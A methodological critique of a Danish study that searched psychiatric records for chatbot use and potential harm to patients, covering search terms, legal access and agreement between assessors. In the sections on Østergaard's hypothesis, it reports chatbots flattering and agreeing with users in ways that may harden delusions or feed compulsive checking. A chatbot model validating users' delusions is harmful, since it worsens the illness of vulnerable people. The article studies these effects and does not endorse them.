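# How the Aarhus study searched ten million psychiatric notes for chatbot use

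## What the Aarhus team wanted to know and what records it had

In February 2026, three researchers at Aarhus University and Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark published a short article in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026). Chatbots are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that hold conversations in everyday language. The researchers searched 10,712,856 clinical notes by computer for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings. Clinical notes are the free-text entries that staff write in a patient's record after a contact or an observation, and these concerned 53,974 patients whom the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The search returned 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of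 the researchers read these and judged that the notes of 38 patients were compatible with chatbot use having contributed to symptoms, most often by worsening a delusion. The work had no external funding, and a preprint appeared in November 2025.

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) gives the examples of believing that one is a divine messenger or is under secret surveillance. Mania is a period of abnormally raised mood and energy, often with little sleep and grand ideas. Delusions can accompany mania and are also typical of schizophrenia. Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations.

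### From a guess to a search

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who leads the Aarhus group, suspected that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions before any case had been documented. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he had a "gut feeling" about this risk after trying ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022. He described his concern in an August 2023 editorial in the journal Schizophrenia Bulletin. Chatting with such a program feels like talking to a living person, although the user knows it is a machine. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Østergaard thought this "cognitive dissonance" might set off psychosis in people already disposed to it. He also argued that few users understand how a chatbot arrives at its answers, which leaves room for paranoia, according to the summary of the editorial in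 *The Parallel Consultation*.

Østergaard had no verified case and made up examples of what clinicians might see, such as a patient who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot, or one who believes he has devised a climate plan that will save the planet with ChatGPT's help. Two years later, he wrote in *Chatbots and delusions* (2025) that the original concern had rested only on speculation. That editorial also extends the hypothesis to mania.

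By then he thought the situation had changed. He explained why in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), published in Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica, which later published the record search. Chatbot users, their relatives and journalists had been writing to him about episodes that resembled his invented ones, in which very long chat sessions turned odd ideas into firm beliefs. Dolan reports that monthly views of the 2023 editorial had risen from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. Østergaard also proposed a more definite mechanism. Chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them, which is known as sycophancy, because developers train the underlying models partly on users' approval. When a user prone to psychosis offers a slightly improbable thought, the chatbot confirms it and the user goes a step further. After enough rounds,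 the thought may have become a delusion.

As evidence the letters and the readership figures were thin. Page views measure attention, and they rose during a burst of press coverage. People who write to a professor about his own hypothesis have usually decided already what caused the trouble. Østergaard asked for something better, along three tracks:

- **Case reports.** Mental health professionals would describe, with the patient's consent, delusions that had emerged or worsened in connection with chatbot use.
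- **Qualitative interviews.** Researchers would talk at length with patients who had been through this, to learn how it felt from the inside and to form hypotheses about the mechanism.
- **Experiments.** Volunteers would interact with chatbots while researchers measured what happened to their thoughts, mood and brain activity. Some of these experiments would vary how readily the chatbot agrees with the user.

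In mid-2025, nearly all reported cases of delusions linked to chatbots came from news media and online forums. Newspapers reported that Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, spent up to sixteen hours a day with ChatGPT and came to believe he was living in a simulated reality. The Wall Street Journal described a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness who had long conversations with ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby", and became convinced that the people around him were conspiring against him. The case ended fatally. Reporters can read chat logs and talk to families, but they cannot examine the patient, they seldom see the medical file, and they choose cases that make good stories. Psychiatric services, which do examine patients, had published very little, and clinicians' own case reports began to appear only around the end of 2025.

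Searching existing records resembles the first track. The main difference is that most of the clinicians who wrote the Aarhus notes did not have the chatbot question in mind, whereas Østergaard had asked for clinicians who would examine a patient with that question in mind and then write up the case. Using existing notes let the team cover more patients faster, but the team could not ask those patients anything further.

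Østergaard came to the subject with a view. "Personally, I'm quite certain that there is a causal relationship," he told Aarhus University in 2025, adding that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" and that the hypothesis needed empirical testing. Senior researchers often state a view publicly before they have the data, but that is still a reason to examine closely who judged the notes and by what rule.

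Olsen and colleagues wanted to know whether the records of a large psychiatric service contained "reports compatible with potentially harmful consequences" of chatbot use. A handful of cases would be enough to answer yes, but wouldn't establish how often harm occurs or whether the same patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot. Finding such reports would also be more informative than finding none, because staff who never ask about chatbots won't record their use, even if patients are using them.

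The public presentation went somewhat further than the study's aim. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says the findings support the hypothesis that chatbot use "can have significant negative consequences" for people with mental illness. In the same statement, the researchers caution that they have not documented a direct causal relationship.

### One region's psychiatric records

The Central Denmark Region, one of five Danish regions, has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Its psychiatric services provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care. Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024) used earlier records from the same services in *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*. They counted ward stays, outpatient visits, home visits and phone consultations as contacts. Each contact leaves a time stamp and a diagnosis in the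 electronic health record, which holds a patient's notes, diagnoses and treatment.

Denmark has universal health care and no private psychiatric hospitals, so almost everybody in the region who needs hospital psychiatric care ends up in one record system, whatever their income. That makes the system unusually well suited to this kind of search. However, it has no psychiatric notes on people who see only a general practitioner or never seek help. The 53,974 patients were all ill enough to reach specialist care, so they don't represent chatbot users in general.

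Doctors and other staff write clinical notes. *Using Electronic Patient Records to Discover Disease Correlations and Stratify Patient Cohorts* analysed treatment, nursing and discharge notes from Sct. Hans, another Danish psychiatric hospital, but left out a few non-medical types such as social workers' notes. The best description of notes from the Central Denmark services is in *Lexical stability of psychiatric clinical notes from electronic health records* by Hansen, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2023), which analysed 14.8 million notes from 2011 to 2021. Staff there file each note under a label such as "current mental state", "current social state" or "medication". The notes include what patients report and what staff observe, and may also combine information from earlier notes. Across the 17 types that Hansen and colleagues selected, notes averaged 71.5 tokens, counting both words and punctuation,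 so a typical note is a few sentences long.

The chatbot study covered 10.7 million notes, which works out at about 198 per patient in less than three years. Reading each one for ten seconds would take a person nearly 30,000 hours, so the team first used a computer to search the notes for particular words, then read only the notes that the search returned.

Staff write these notes to help themselves and their colleagues treat the patient. They record what the patient said that day, how she seemed, what dose she takes and what should happen next. A researcher studying chatbot use would instead ask every patient the same questions at set times, use an agreed definition of heavy use, and record "no" as carefully as "yes". In a treatment record the "no" is usually missing. Doctors in the Central Denmark services do not routinely ask about patients' use of technology, as Petrova points out, so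 the study includes only cases in which the subject happened to come up and someone thought it worth writing down. A patient who talks to ChatGPT every night but doesn't mention it looks the same in the records as one who has never used it.

The lack of a research purpose is also an advantage, because most of these clinicians were not collecting cases to fit a hypothesis. They wrote while treating the patient, without the hindsight of a relative talking to a reporter a year later. This advantage probably shrank over the period, because staff also read news stories about chatbots. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in notes about harmful use to greater awareness of the technology among the staff who write them.

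Treatment records can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with patients. Hansen and colleagues found that notes labelled "Conclusion" fell from an average of 2.7% of all notes to 0.3% after the third quarter of 2020, because the administration had replaced the label with "Evaluation/conclusion". A researcher who counted only the old label could have mistaken this for a change in what psychiatrists wrote. No document recorded the new label, and the team learned of it by asking the office that runs the system. In other respects the notes were steady. Of 2,988 data points on wording, sentence structure, length and note type, the statistical test flagged 17 as possible breaks. This is reassuring for searches that use established symptom words, but less helpful for "ChatGPT", because the data for that analysis ended in November 2021, before the name existed.

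Outsiders cannot easily check any of this against the original notes. Danish privacy law restricts the notes to projects that are run by employees of the Region and approved by its legal office, as Hansen and colleagues explain for their own data. An independent team elsewhere therefore could not simply request the 181 notes and reread them, though it could repeat the method on its own hospital's records.

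### What kind of study this is

The 38 patients form a case series, a group of patients described together because they share a feature, with no comparison group. Doctors have long used case series to warn of something new. The method is quick and can show that something occurs and what it looks like. But because every patient was chosen for the shared feature, the series includes no one who used a chatbot and stayed well, or who got worse without using one.

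A cohort study takes a defined group of people, records who was exposed to a suspected cause, and compares how many of the exposed and unexposed fall ill. The records of the Central Denmark services can support cohort research on some questions. *The PSYchiatric Clinical Outcome Prediction (PSYCOP) cohort* describes a database of all 119,291 patients who had at least one contact with the services between January 2011 and October 2020. Perfalk and colleagues used a later version of the database to study 50,634 discharges from voluntary hospital stays, and found that 1,672 of them, or about 3.3%, were followed by an involuntary admission within 180 days. They could calculate that percentage because the services routinely register involuntary admissions, so a patient without an entry almost certainly had none.

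No such register exists for chatbot use. Like a cohort study, the Aarhus study started from a defined group, all 53,974 patients, but the team knew that a patient used chatbots only if somebody had written it down. The remaining patients included both users and non-users, and nobody could tell them apart.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign the exposure. They might give half of a group of volunteers a chatbot that agrees readily and the other half one that pushes back, then compare how firmly the two halves hold their beliefs some weeks later. Because the assignment is random, the two halves should be alike on average in illness, sleep, loneliness and everything else that might matter, so a difference too large to be due to chance points to the chatbot. Østergaard's third track is research of this type. It is slow, and it needs ethical safeguards because the researchers would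 be deliberately exposing people to something they suspect is harmful. A search of existing notes exposes nobody to anything new, and a small team can do it without a grant.

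## Choosing the patients, the period and the search words

The notes are confidential, so Olsen and colleagues needed permission to search them. The legal office of the Central Denmark Region gave it under section 46 of the Danish Health Care Act. The team did not ask patients for consent, and no research ethics committee reviewed the project, both of which Danish law allows.

### Permission in place of consent

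Section 46 of the act gives researchers two ways to get access to patient records, according to the March 2025 version on Retsinformation, the Danish state's online law database. If a project needs a research ethics committee's permission, that permission also covers access to the records. If the project falls outside the ethics laws, the regional council can approve access instead, as long as it is a specific project of substantial interest to society. The council sets conditions and has 35 days to decide. Its approval in effect takes the place of patients' consent. Researchers don't need the approval if the patients have consented in writing, according to Sundheds- og Ældreministeriet's *Vejledning om ansøgningsproceduren i forbindelse med videregivelse af patientjournaloplysninger* (2020), the health ministry's guide for applicants.

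The chatbot study was not covered by the ethics laws because it used only records. Under the research ethics act (Retsinformation, 2020), a study based on registers or questionnaires goes to an ethics committee only if it includes human biological material, such as blood or tissue.

A government order of June 2020, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om videregivelse af oplysninger om enkeltpersoners helbredsforhold og andre fortrolige oplysninger*, sets the conditions for using the records. Researchers normally receive records in a form that does not directly identify anyone. They may hold no more data than the study needs, and at the end they must delete, anonymise, return or archive it. Only health professionals employed in the health service may look up records themselves, and only for research that is part of their job. Under the act, nobody may publish the information in a form that readers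 can trace to a person. Researchers may contact a patient afterwards only if the clinicians who treated that patient agree.

These rules limit what a reader of the study can see. A neighbour might recognise a man from an account of his delusion that gave his age, his diagnosis and the chatbot's part in it, so published examples have to stay short. There is also less outside scrutiny at the start. An ethics committee must consider a project's scientific standard before giving permission, whereas regional approval depends on whether the research matters to society and needs the data. The law therefore did not require anyone outside the team to check the search words before the search, although those words determined which notes the two readers would see.

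### Everyone with one contact

The team included everyone who had at least one contact with the region's psychiatric services between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, or 1,016 days. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the period starts three months before anyone in Denmark could have used it.

Those three months serve as a small check. A note from October 2022 that contained "ChatGPT" would have to be a mistake, and one that contained "chatbot" would concern an older program, such as the automatic helper on a shop's website. The early start also has a small drawback, because the 53,974 patients include any whose only contact was in October 2022, when no clinician could have written "ChatGPT" in their records.

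The period ended just as public interest was rising, so most of the notes were written before the burst of press coverage. But the search doesn't cover how patients have used the newer chatbots of late 2025 and 2026.

Patients needed only one contact to be included, so the study covered both people who came once to the emergency department and people who spent a year on a ward. The average was 198 notes per patient, but the number varied widely between patients. This matters because each note is another chance for staff to use a search word. Across the whole study, about one note in 59,000 matched. If every note had that same chance, a patient with 20 notes would have a 0.03% chance of turning up in the search, and a patient with 2,000 notes about 3.3%. In practice the chance also depends on the patient's age, interests and illness, but the search is still more likely to find patients whom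 staff see often and write about at length. These tend to be the most severely ill, so a diagnosis that brings long hospital stays could look more strongly linked to chatbots than it is.

### Twenty-two entries, one of them twice

Olsen and colleagues searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, which they got by asking ChatGPT for likely misspellings. This was sensible, since staff type notes quickly and many were writing these words for the first time. Petrova gives "chatboot", "ChatGBT" and "ChatJPT" as examples of the typing errors that the variants caught.

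The list names no product other than ChatGPT. This seems reasonable, because ChatGPT was by far the best-known chatbot in these years and people often use its name for the whole category. For example, a Danish report on young people by VIVE, a social research centre, uses "ChatGPT" in its chapter headings and "AI-chatbots" in its main findings. The search also finds a note about a conversation with Google's Gemini if the clinician wrote "chatbot". Leaving out other product names makes the search miss a note only when the note names one of those products and contains neither "ChatGPT" nor "chatbot".

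The printed list includes "ChatGBT" twice, so its 22 entries amount to 21 distinct terms. It also omits the one-word spelling "ChatGTP", although swapping two neighbouring letters is a common typing error.

Olsen and colleagues do not state whether the computer looked for whole words only or also for the terms inside longer words, which is a more serious uncertainty. The difference would be modest in English, but Danish attaches "the" to the end of the noun, so "a chatbot" is "en chatbot" and "the chatbot" is "chatbotten". Simonsen (2022) uses "chatbotten" in the text of an article about chatbots in language teaching in the journal LexicoNordica. Clinicians would often need this form, for example to record that a patient had asked the chatbot about her medication. Danish also writes compounds as one word, so "chatbot conversations" becomes "chatbotsamtaler".

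If the computer matched parts of words, "chatbot" alone would find all of these forms. At least five entries ("chatbott", "chatbotts", "chatbote", "ChatGPTT" and "ChatGPT3") would be redundant, because each begins with another term on the list, so at most 16 of the 21 terms would affect the results. If the computer matched only whole words, those five entries could find extra notes, but the search would miss any note that contained only "chatbotten". It could miss many notes this way, because "chatbotten" is correct everyday Danish, not a rare misspelling.

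The article doesn't say whether the search used partial matching, but the group used it in both of its earlier searches of the same kind, so it probably did here too. If so, the five unnecessary entries were harmless, though they suggest that nobody checked ChatGPT's proposed terms against the way the search worked.

A language model is also an odd source for the typing errors of Danish psychiatric staff, because it can suggest plausible misspellings but has no access to the notes. Spelling programs commonly measure errors in steps, where each step adds a letter, drops one, replaces one or swaps two neighbours. With the 29 letters of the Danish alphabet, 434 different strings lie one step away from "chatgpt": 225 by adding a letter, 196 by replacing one, 7 by dropping one and 6 by swapping two. Ten guesses cover very few of these. Most of the 434 will never occur in practice, but a search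 of the notes would show which ones do. The computer could have listed every distinct word in the 10.7 million notes that lay within one or two steps of either main term, and a person could then have gone through that list in an afternoon to find the errors that staff really made.

### What no spelling variant catches

Even with better spelling, the search would miss notes that refer to a chatbot in other words. A clinician might write only "Gemini", "Copilot", "Claude" or "Replika" (an artificial companion app). She might also write "AI" or "kunstig intelligens" (Danish for artificial intelligence), or repeat the patient's short form, such as "GPT" or "chat".

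Patients also give chatbots names. The man in the Wall Street Journal story called ChatGPT "Bobby", and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only his conversations with Bobby. A patient who believes that a conscious being is speaking to him through his phone may never mention ChatGPT, and the clinician may not realise that a chatbot is involved. If so, the search is most likely to miss some of the patients Østergaard was most worried about. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

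Some of these words would have returned many irrelevant notes. "AI" occurs in "mail" and "chat" in "Snapchat", so a search for parts of words would return every note that mentions an email or Snapchat. "Claude" is also a man's name, and GPT is an older name for a liver enzyme that doctors measure in blood tests. Searching for "AI" only where it stands alone would remove most of the false matches for that term.

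The team could probably have included "kunstig intelligens" ("artificial intelligence") without much extra reading, because the phrase has hardly any other meaning. Only 181 notes matched the search, so the team could have used a much longer list of search words. The same research group had once read more than eleven thousand notes for a single short paper.

### Two earlier searches of the same records

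Rohde, Jefsen and colleagues (2020), in *Psychiatric Symptoms Related to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, searched the 412,804 notes that the region's psychiatric services wrote about 14,561 adult patients between 1 February and 23 March 2020. The search used six words, given in English as "corona", "COVID", "virus", "epidemic", "pandemic" and "contaminate/contamination", and included compound words. It returned 11,072 notes.

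Two readers split these notes, one taking 5,514 and the other 5,558. They scored each note 0 if it described no psychiatric symptom related to the pandemic, 1 if it possibly did and 2 if it did. The first reading produced 9,405 zeros, 695 ones and 972 twos. Both readers then reread the 695 notes scored 1 and changed 310 to 0 and 385 to 2, with Østergaard available when they could not agree. That left 1,357 notes on 918 patients that described pandemic-related symptoms, most often anxiety.

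The readers also had to separate illness from reasonable worry in a frightening month. They considered the wording, such as "very worried" or "somewhat worried", and what else they knew about the patient. They counted fear of infection as a symptom in a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder but not in a patient with severe asthma. A companion search of notes from the same weeks on patients under 18 found 113 relevant notes on 94 patients, according to the scoping review *The mental health impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic*.

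Of the 11,072 matching notes, 9,715 were not about pandemic-related symptoms. Most of these were about logistics, such as an appointment that staff had changed to a phone call because of the risk of infection. The word "contamination" must also have matched notes on some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had feared dirt and germs for years.

The permission was also different, because the region's chief medical officer of psychiatry approved the search as a quality development project to help staff detect and treat such symptoms. Denmark's Ministry of Health and the Elderly directs these applications to the management of the place that holds the records, and they don't go through section 46.

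Two years later the group ran a much narrower search. Østergaard, Rohde and Jefsen (2022), in *Deterioration of patients with mental disorders in Denmark coinciding with the invasion*, looked for the effect of the war in Ukraine on adult patients in the region. They searched 567,647 notes on 16,341 patients, dated 1 January to 8 March 2022. Their only search term was "ukrain", with any letters or symbols before or after it. It would find "Ukraine", "ukrainsk" (Ukrainian) and "Ukrainekrigen" (the Ukraine war), and unrelated Danish words are unlikely to contain it.

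The search returned 502 notes on 369 patients, and the number of notes rose sharply after the Russian invasion on 24 February. Rohde and Jefsen each read the same 100 notes, drawn at random from the 502, and discussed any they were unsure of or disagreed on. They judged that 62 of the notes, on 58 patients, described a worsening probably due to the war. Anxiety was the most common form, at 29%, and 11% involved delusions or hallucinations.

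With a sample of 100, the true share for all 502 notes could be anywhere from about 52% to 71% through chance alone. Aarhus University's press release, *The war in Ukraine impacts patients with mental disorders*, gives 62% as the share of all the notes that referred to Ukraine and doesn't mention the sample.

### A wide net or a clean catch

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are true cases. Adding words to the search list never lowers sensitivity, since every note that matched before still matches. But the added words usually bring in a larger proportion of irrelevant notes than the first, most obvious words did, so precision tends to fall.

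| Search | Notes searched | Matching notes | Share of notes that matched | Share of matches judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Rohde and colleagues | 412,804 | 11,072 | 2.7% (1 in 37) | 12% of notes |
| Ukraine, Østergaard and colleagues | 567,647 | 502 | 0.09% (1 in 1,131) | 62% of 100 sampled notes |
| Chatbots, Olsen and colleagues | 10,712,856 | 181 | 0.0017% (1 in 59,187) | 30% of patients (38 of 126) |

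The COVID-19 search had low precision, so readers went through about eight notes for each one they kept, compared with about 1.6 in the Ukraine search. Østergaard and colleagues deliberately kept the Ukraine search narrow to get high specificity "at the cost of sensitivity". It would have missed a note about a patient who was terrified of "the war" or of Putin if the note did not mention Ukraine.

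Specificity is the share of non-cases that a search correctly leaves out. When nearly all notes are non-cases, specificity can be high even if most of the results are irrelevant. The COVID-19 search correctly left out roughly 97.6% of the irrelevant notes, but 88% of what it returned was irrelevant. Precision, the share of results that are relevant, is more useful to anyone who has to read them.

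A broader search also makes it harder to read every note carefully. Rohde and colleagues had 11,072 notes, and one person read most of them. The chatbot study had 181, so both of its assessors could read every note independently. A longer word list would have given them more to read, but the team could have taken on several times as many notes, still far fewer than 11,072, and had two people read them all.

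The match rates alone are not enough to rank the three searches by sensitivity, because a low rate can mean either that staff rarely wrote about the subject or that the search missed much of what they wrote. The COVID-19 rate is nearly 1,600 times the chatbot rate, but the word list explains only part of the difference. Denmark announced its lockdown on 11 March 2020, and within days the virus affected almost every appointment. Chatbots came up in slightly more than one note a week, in a service that wrote about 10,500 notes a day.

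The lowest match rate also did not come with the highest precision. A note containing "ChatGPT" is very likely to be about ChatGPT, but many patients use it for ordinary purposes, and the assessors were looking for notes compatible with harm. A psychiatric note from March 2022 containing the word "Ukraine" was more likely to describe distress.

Østergaard and colleagues advised against reading the results of their Ukraine study "from an absolute perspective", because staff had not asked patients about the war systematically and the search was narrow. They trusted the jump in notes after the invasion instead. The same two weaknesses apply to the 181 notes in the chatbot study, but there is no equivalent jump, because chatbot use spread gradually over the whole period while staff were also becoming more aware of chatbots. The comparison over time, which was the strongest part of the Ukraine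 study, is therefore much weaker in the chatbot study.

### How the team could have measured the misses

Researchers can measure a search's precision by reading the notes it returns, but to measure its sensitivity they also have to read notes it did not return. None of the three studies reports doing the second check.

Notes about chatbot use are so rare that reading a random sample of non-matching notes, the simplest method, is a poor way to estimate what the search missed. If a sample of *n* notes contains no relevant ones, the true share is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Finding none in 3,000 notes would put the share below 0.1%. But 0.1% of 10.7 million is more than 10,000 notes, so the sample could not rule out that a search that found 181 notes had missed 10,000. To show that the search had missed fewer notes than it found, the team would have had to read about 178,000 notes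 without finding a relevant one, which would take nearly 500 hours at ten seconds per note.

Sampling only notes that were more likely to mention chatbots would need far less reading. The team could have run a second, wider search, with "AI" as a separate word, "kunstig intelligens", "GPT" and the names of other products, and set aside the notes that had already matched. Suppose, for illustration, that this left 5,000 notes, and that the team read 500 of them at random and found 10 about chatbot use. At that rate, the 5,000 would contain about 100 missed notes. If all 181 original matches were about chatbot use, the first list would have found 181 out of 281, a sensitivity of about 64%. The estimate would be rough with only 10 hits, and too high because the wider list would also miss some notes. Even so, it would have given readers a figure for sensitivity, which they now lack.

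As another check, the team could have read all the notes of the 126 patients with a match. At the average of 198 notes each, that is about 25,000 notes, or roughly 70 hours of reading at the same pace. Staff had already mentioned a chatbot in each of these records, so other notes in the same record probably refer to it too, sometimes in words that are not on the list. The team could have added those words and run the search again on everyone. This check might still miss wording that occurs only in the records of patients the first search did not find.

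Neither check would find the patients whose chatbot use nobody wrote down, which is why Østergaard, in Aarhus University's statement on the study, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". The word list also misses some of the recorded cases, which compounds the loss. If staff had recorded one harmful case in five, and the search had found 80% of those, it would have found 16% of all harmful cases. Better search words could raise the 80%, but the share recorded would rise only if staff asked patients about chatbot use.

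After the COVID-19 search, Rohde and colleagues gave staff three questions for starting a conversation about the pandemic, beginning with how the patient felt about everything that was happening. Similar questions about chatbots would help clinicians find patients who are in trouble. They would also lead to more mentions of chatbots in the records, so researchers repeating the search would have to work out how much of any increase came from patients using chatbots more and how much came from staff asking about them more.

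## Reading the 181 notes and sorting the patients

Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the 181 matching notes. According to Petrova, they first judged the notes independently, then discussed any disagreements until they agreed. They used a written criterion for potential harm and labelled each patient who met it by the single dominant type of symptom. Østergaard, who had already said publicly that he was quite certain of a causal link, was not an assessor.

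The assessors had little text to work with. The 181 notes covered 126 patients, so at most 55 patients had more than one matching note, and at least 71, more than half, had only one. A typical note in these services is a few sentences long.

### What counted as potential harm

The team classed a patient's chatbot use as potentially harmful if the notes were compatible with use that "potentially contributes" to symptoms. Its examples were delusions or mania that a chatbot may have fed, compulsive checking, calorie counting by a patient with an eating disorder, and queries about suicide methods.

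This criterion is easy to meet, because "contributes" allows the chatbot to be one cause among several, even a minor one, and "potentially" means the note only has to leave that possibility open. Suppose a man has stopped taking his medication, sleeps three hours a night and talks to ChatGPT about his mission to save the world. He meets the criterion even if he would have become manic without the chatbot.

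*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and mental state, but not the primary cause of the psychosis. The Aarhus study would have counted this patient as a case, and also someone whose chatbot had contributed far less.

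Drug safety researchers face a similar problem when they judge whether a medicine caused a patient's symptom, and they usually grade how likely it is. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes how four experienced specialists judged 48 suspected drug reactions among patients admitted to South African hospitals. Two of the four judged each reaction on a World Health Organization scale, which gave 96 judgements: 8 "definite", 11 "probable", 30 "possible", 34 "unlikely" and 13 "unassessable". Of these, 49 count as drug reactions if "possible" is enough, but only 19 do if the threshold is "probable".

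"Potentially contributes" is close to "possible" on that scale, so a stricter rule would probably have left fewer than 38 cases, perhaps far fewer. Østergaard and colleagues had used a stricter rule in their earlier Ukraine study, where they counted a note only if it described a worsening "likely attributable" to the war.

Two situations the criterion covers are especially hard to interpret. The first is a delusion about a chatbot. A man who believes that an intelligence agency is watching him through ChatGPT counts as a case, although he may never have opened the program. People with psychosis have had similar fears about radio and television, and without chatbots he might have had the same fear about his phone. His case would be different if he had told ChatGPT about his suspicion every night and received sympathetic answers, but a short note may not show which happened. Bergson, Vassall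 and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, put patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use in a separate group. That group was as large as the group of patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis.

Queries about suicide methods are the other difficult situation. Someone who is already planning suicide may ask a chatbot a question they would have typed into a search engine a few years ago. The query is then a sign of the illness, and important for the clinician to know about. Whether the chatbot made things worse depends largely on whether it gave dangerous information or refused and urged the person to call a crisis line. A note that records only the question meets the criterion, even though it doesn't show how the chatbot replied.

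A chatbot could more plausibly worsen compulsive checking. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask repeatedly whether a harmless mistake could have hurt someone. Each reassuring answer brings brief relief, which strengthens the urge to ask again. Family members eventually tire of answering, but a chatbot is available all night. But the patient had the disorder before using the chatbot, so the assessors would have needed some sign that the checking had increased.

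A loose criterion suits a first search for warning signs. A strict rule applied to such short notes might have excluded real cases because a clinician had left out a detail. The article's title also includes the word "potentially", and the number can mislead when others repeat it without that word. Aarhus University wrote in the list of facts accompanying its announcement that chatbot use "seemed to have had negative consequences" for the 38 patients. This claim is stronger than the criterion can support, because a note can be compatible with harm without making harm seem likely.

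The team could have kept the loose criterion and recorded a few more facts about each case:

- whether the note showed that the patient had used a chatbot at all
- whether the clinician had linked the chatbot to the symptoms, or only the assessors had
- whether the patient already had the symptom before using the chatbot

The second of these would be particularly useful. A psychiatrist who writes that a patient's delusions have grown since he began talking to ChatGPT has met the patient and perhaps known him for years, while an assessor who sees "delusional" and "ChatGPT" in the same note and suspects a connection has much less to go on. Either kind of note could have put a patient among the 38.

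### How closely the assessors agreed

Two people who apply such an open criterion will sometimes disagree. The main text of the article doesn't report how often Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen did so before they discussed their differences. Researchers commonly report this as Cohen's kappa, a measure of how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula:

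κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of patients on whom the two assessors agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on whom they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The following table shows how 126 patients might have come out after the independent reading. The numbers are invented.

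| | Assessor B: potential harm | Assessor B: no potential harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor A: potential harm** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Assessor A: no potential harm** | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| **Total** | 36 | 90 | 126 |

The assessors agree on 110 patients (30 plus 80), or 87%, but they would agree on many even without reading the notes. If A picked 40 patients at random and B picked 36, on average both would pick 40 × 36 / 126 = 11.4 patients and both would pass over 86 × 90 / 126 = 61.4. That makes about 73 chance agreements, or 58% of the patients. Kappa is therefore (0.873 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578) = 0.70, which means that the assessors agree on 37 more patients than expected by chance, out of a possible 53.

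With 126 patients, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.70 would run from about 0.56 to 0.84.

Suppose the assessors agreed much less. Both mark the same 15 patients, each marks another 23 whom the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 65. They agree on 80 of the 126, or 63%, but they would have agreed on 58% by chance, so kappa is only 0.13.

Discussion could turn either set of judgements into 38 cases. In the first example, the assessors agree on 30 cases and accept half of the 16 disputed ones. In the second, they agree on 15 and accept half of the 46 disputed ones. The published result would be 38 patients by consensus either way, but it would be less reliable in the second example. A stricter or more lenient pair discussing the same disputes could have ended anywhere between 30 and 46 cases in the first example, and between 15 and 61 in the second. With a kappa,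 or just the four numbers in the table, readers would have known which example was closer to the truth.

Agreement on this kind of judgement varies a great deal, so experience elsewhere doesn't settle the matter. The four specialists in the study by Mouton and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.61 with the World Health Organization scale, which relies on overall judgement, but only 0.27 with a flowchart of ten yes-or-no questions. All four had long experience and had practised on ten cases beforehand. Whichever method they used, one leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely". The poor result for the flowchart suggests that a longer and more detailed criterion would not necessarily have helped the Aarhus assessors to agree.

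Bergson and colleagues did report agreement in their American study. Their raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third person decided the rest. They gave no kappa, but it would be roughly 0.79, with chance agreement of about 35%, if the percentage refers to sorting their 73 patients into three groups and both raters used the groups about as often as the final result did. That is encouraging for this type of work, although the Vanderbilt team had a separate group for patients with delusions about AI but no documented use, while the Aarhus team had to decide yes or no for such patients.

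The Aarhus group showed its doubts more clearly in its earlier COVID-19 study. Rohde and colleagues gave doubtful notes a middle score, and 28% of the notes they finally counted had started with that score, so readers can see how much of the result depended on a second look. People outside the team cannot work out the corresponding share of the 38 patients in the chatbot study. Since two people read every chatbot note, the team could also have measured their agreement and reported it in one sentence.

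Studies of medical records often leave this out. *Reliability of medical record abstraction by non-physicians for orthopedic research* cites a review of 986 published studies in which 5% mentioned testing agreement between readers and 0.4% gave the results. In a follow-up ten years later, 13% of studies had tested it. The same review listed other safeguards, including precise definitions, training for the readers, and keeping them unaware of the hypothesis.

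The last of these matters because kappa doesn't detect a bias that both assessors share. If both expect chatbots to be harmful, they may read ambiguous notes the same way, agree almost perfectly and still count too many cases. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen were authors of the study and knew its hypothesis. Outside psychiatrists could have read the notes without knowing it, although they might have guessed it from the repeated mentions of ChatGPT.

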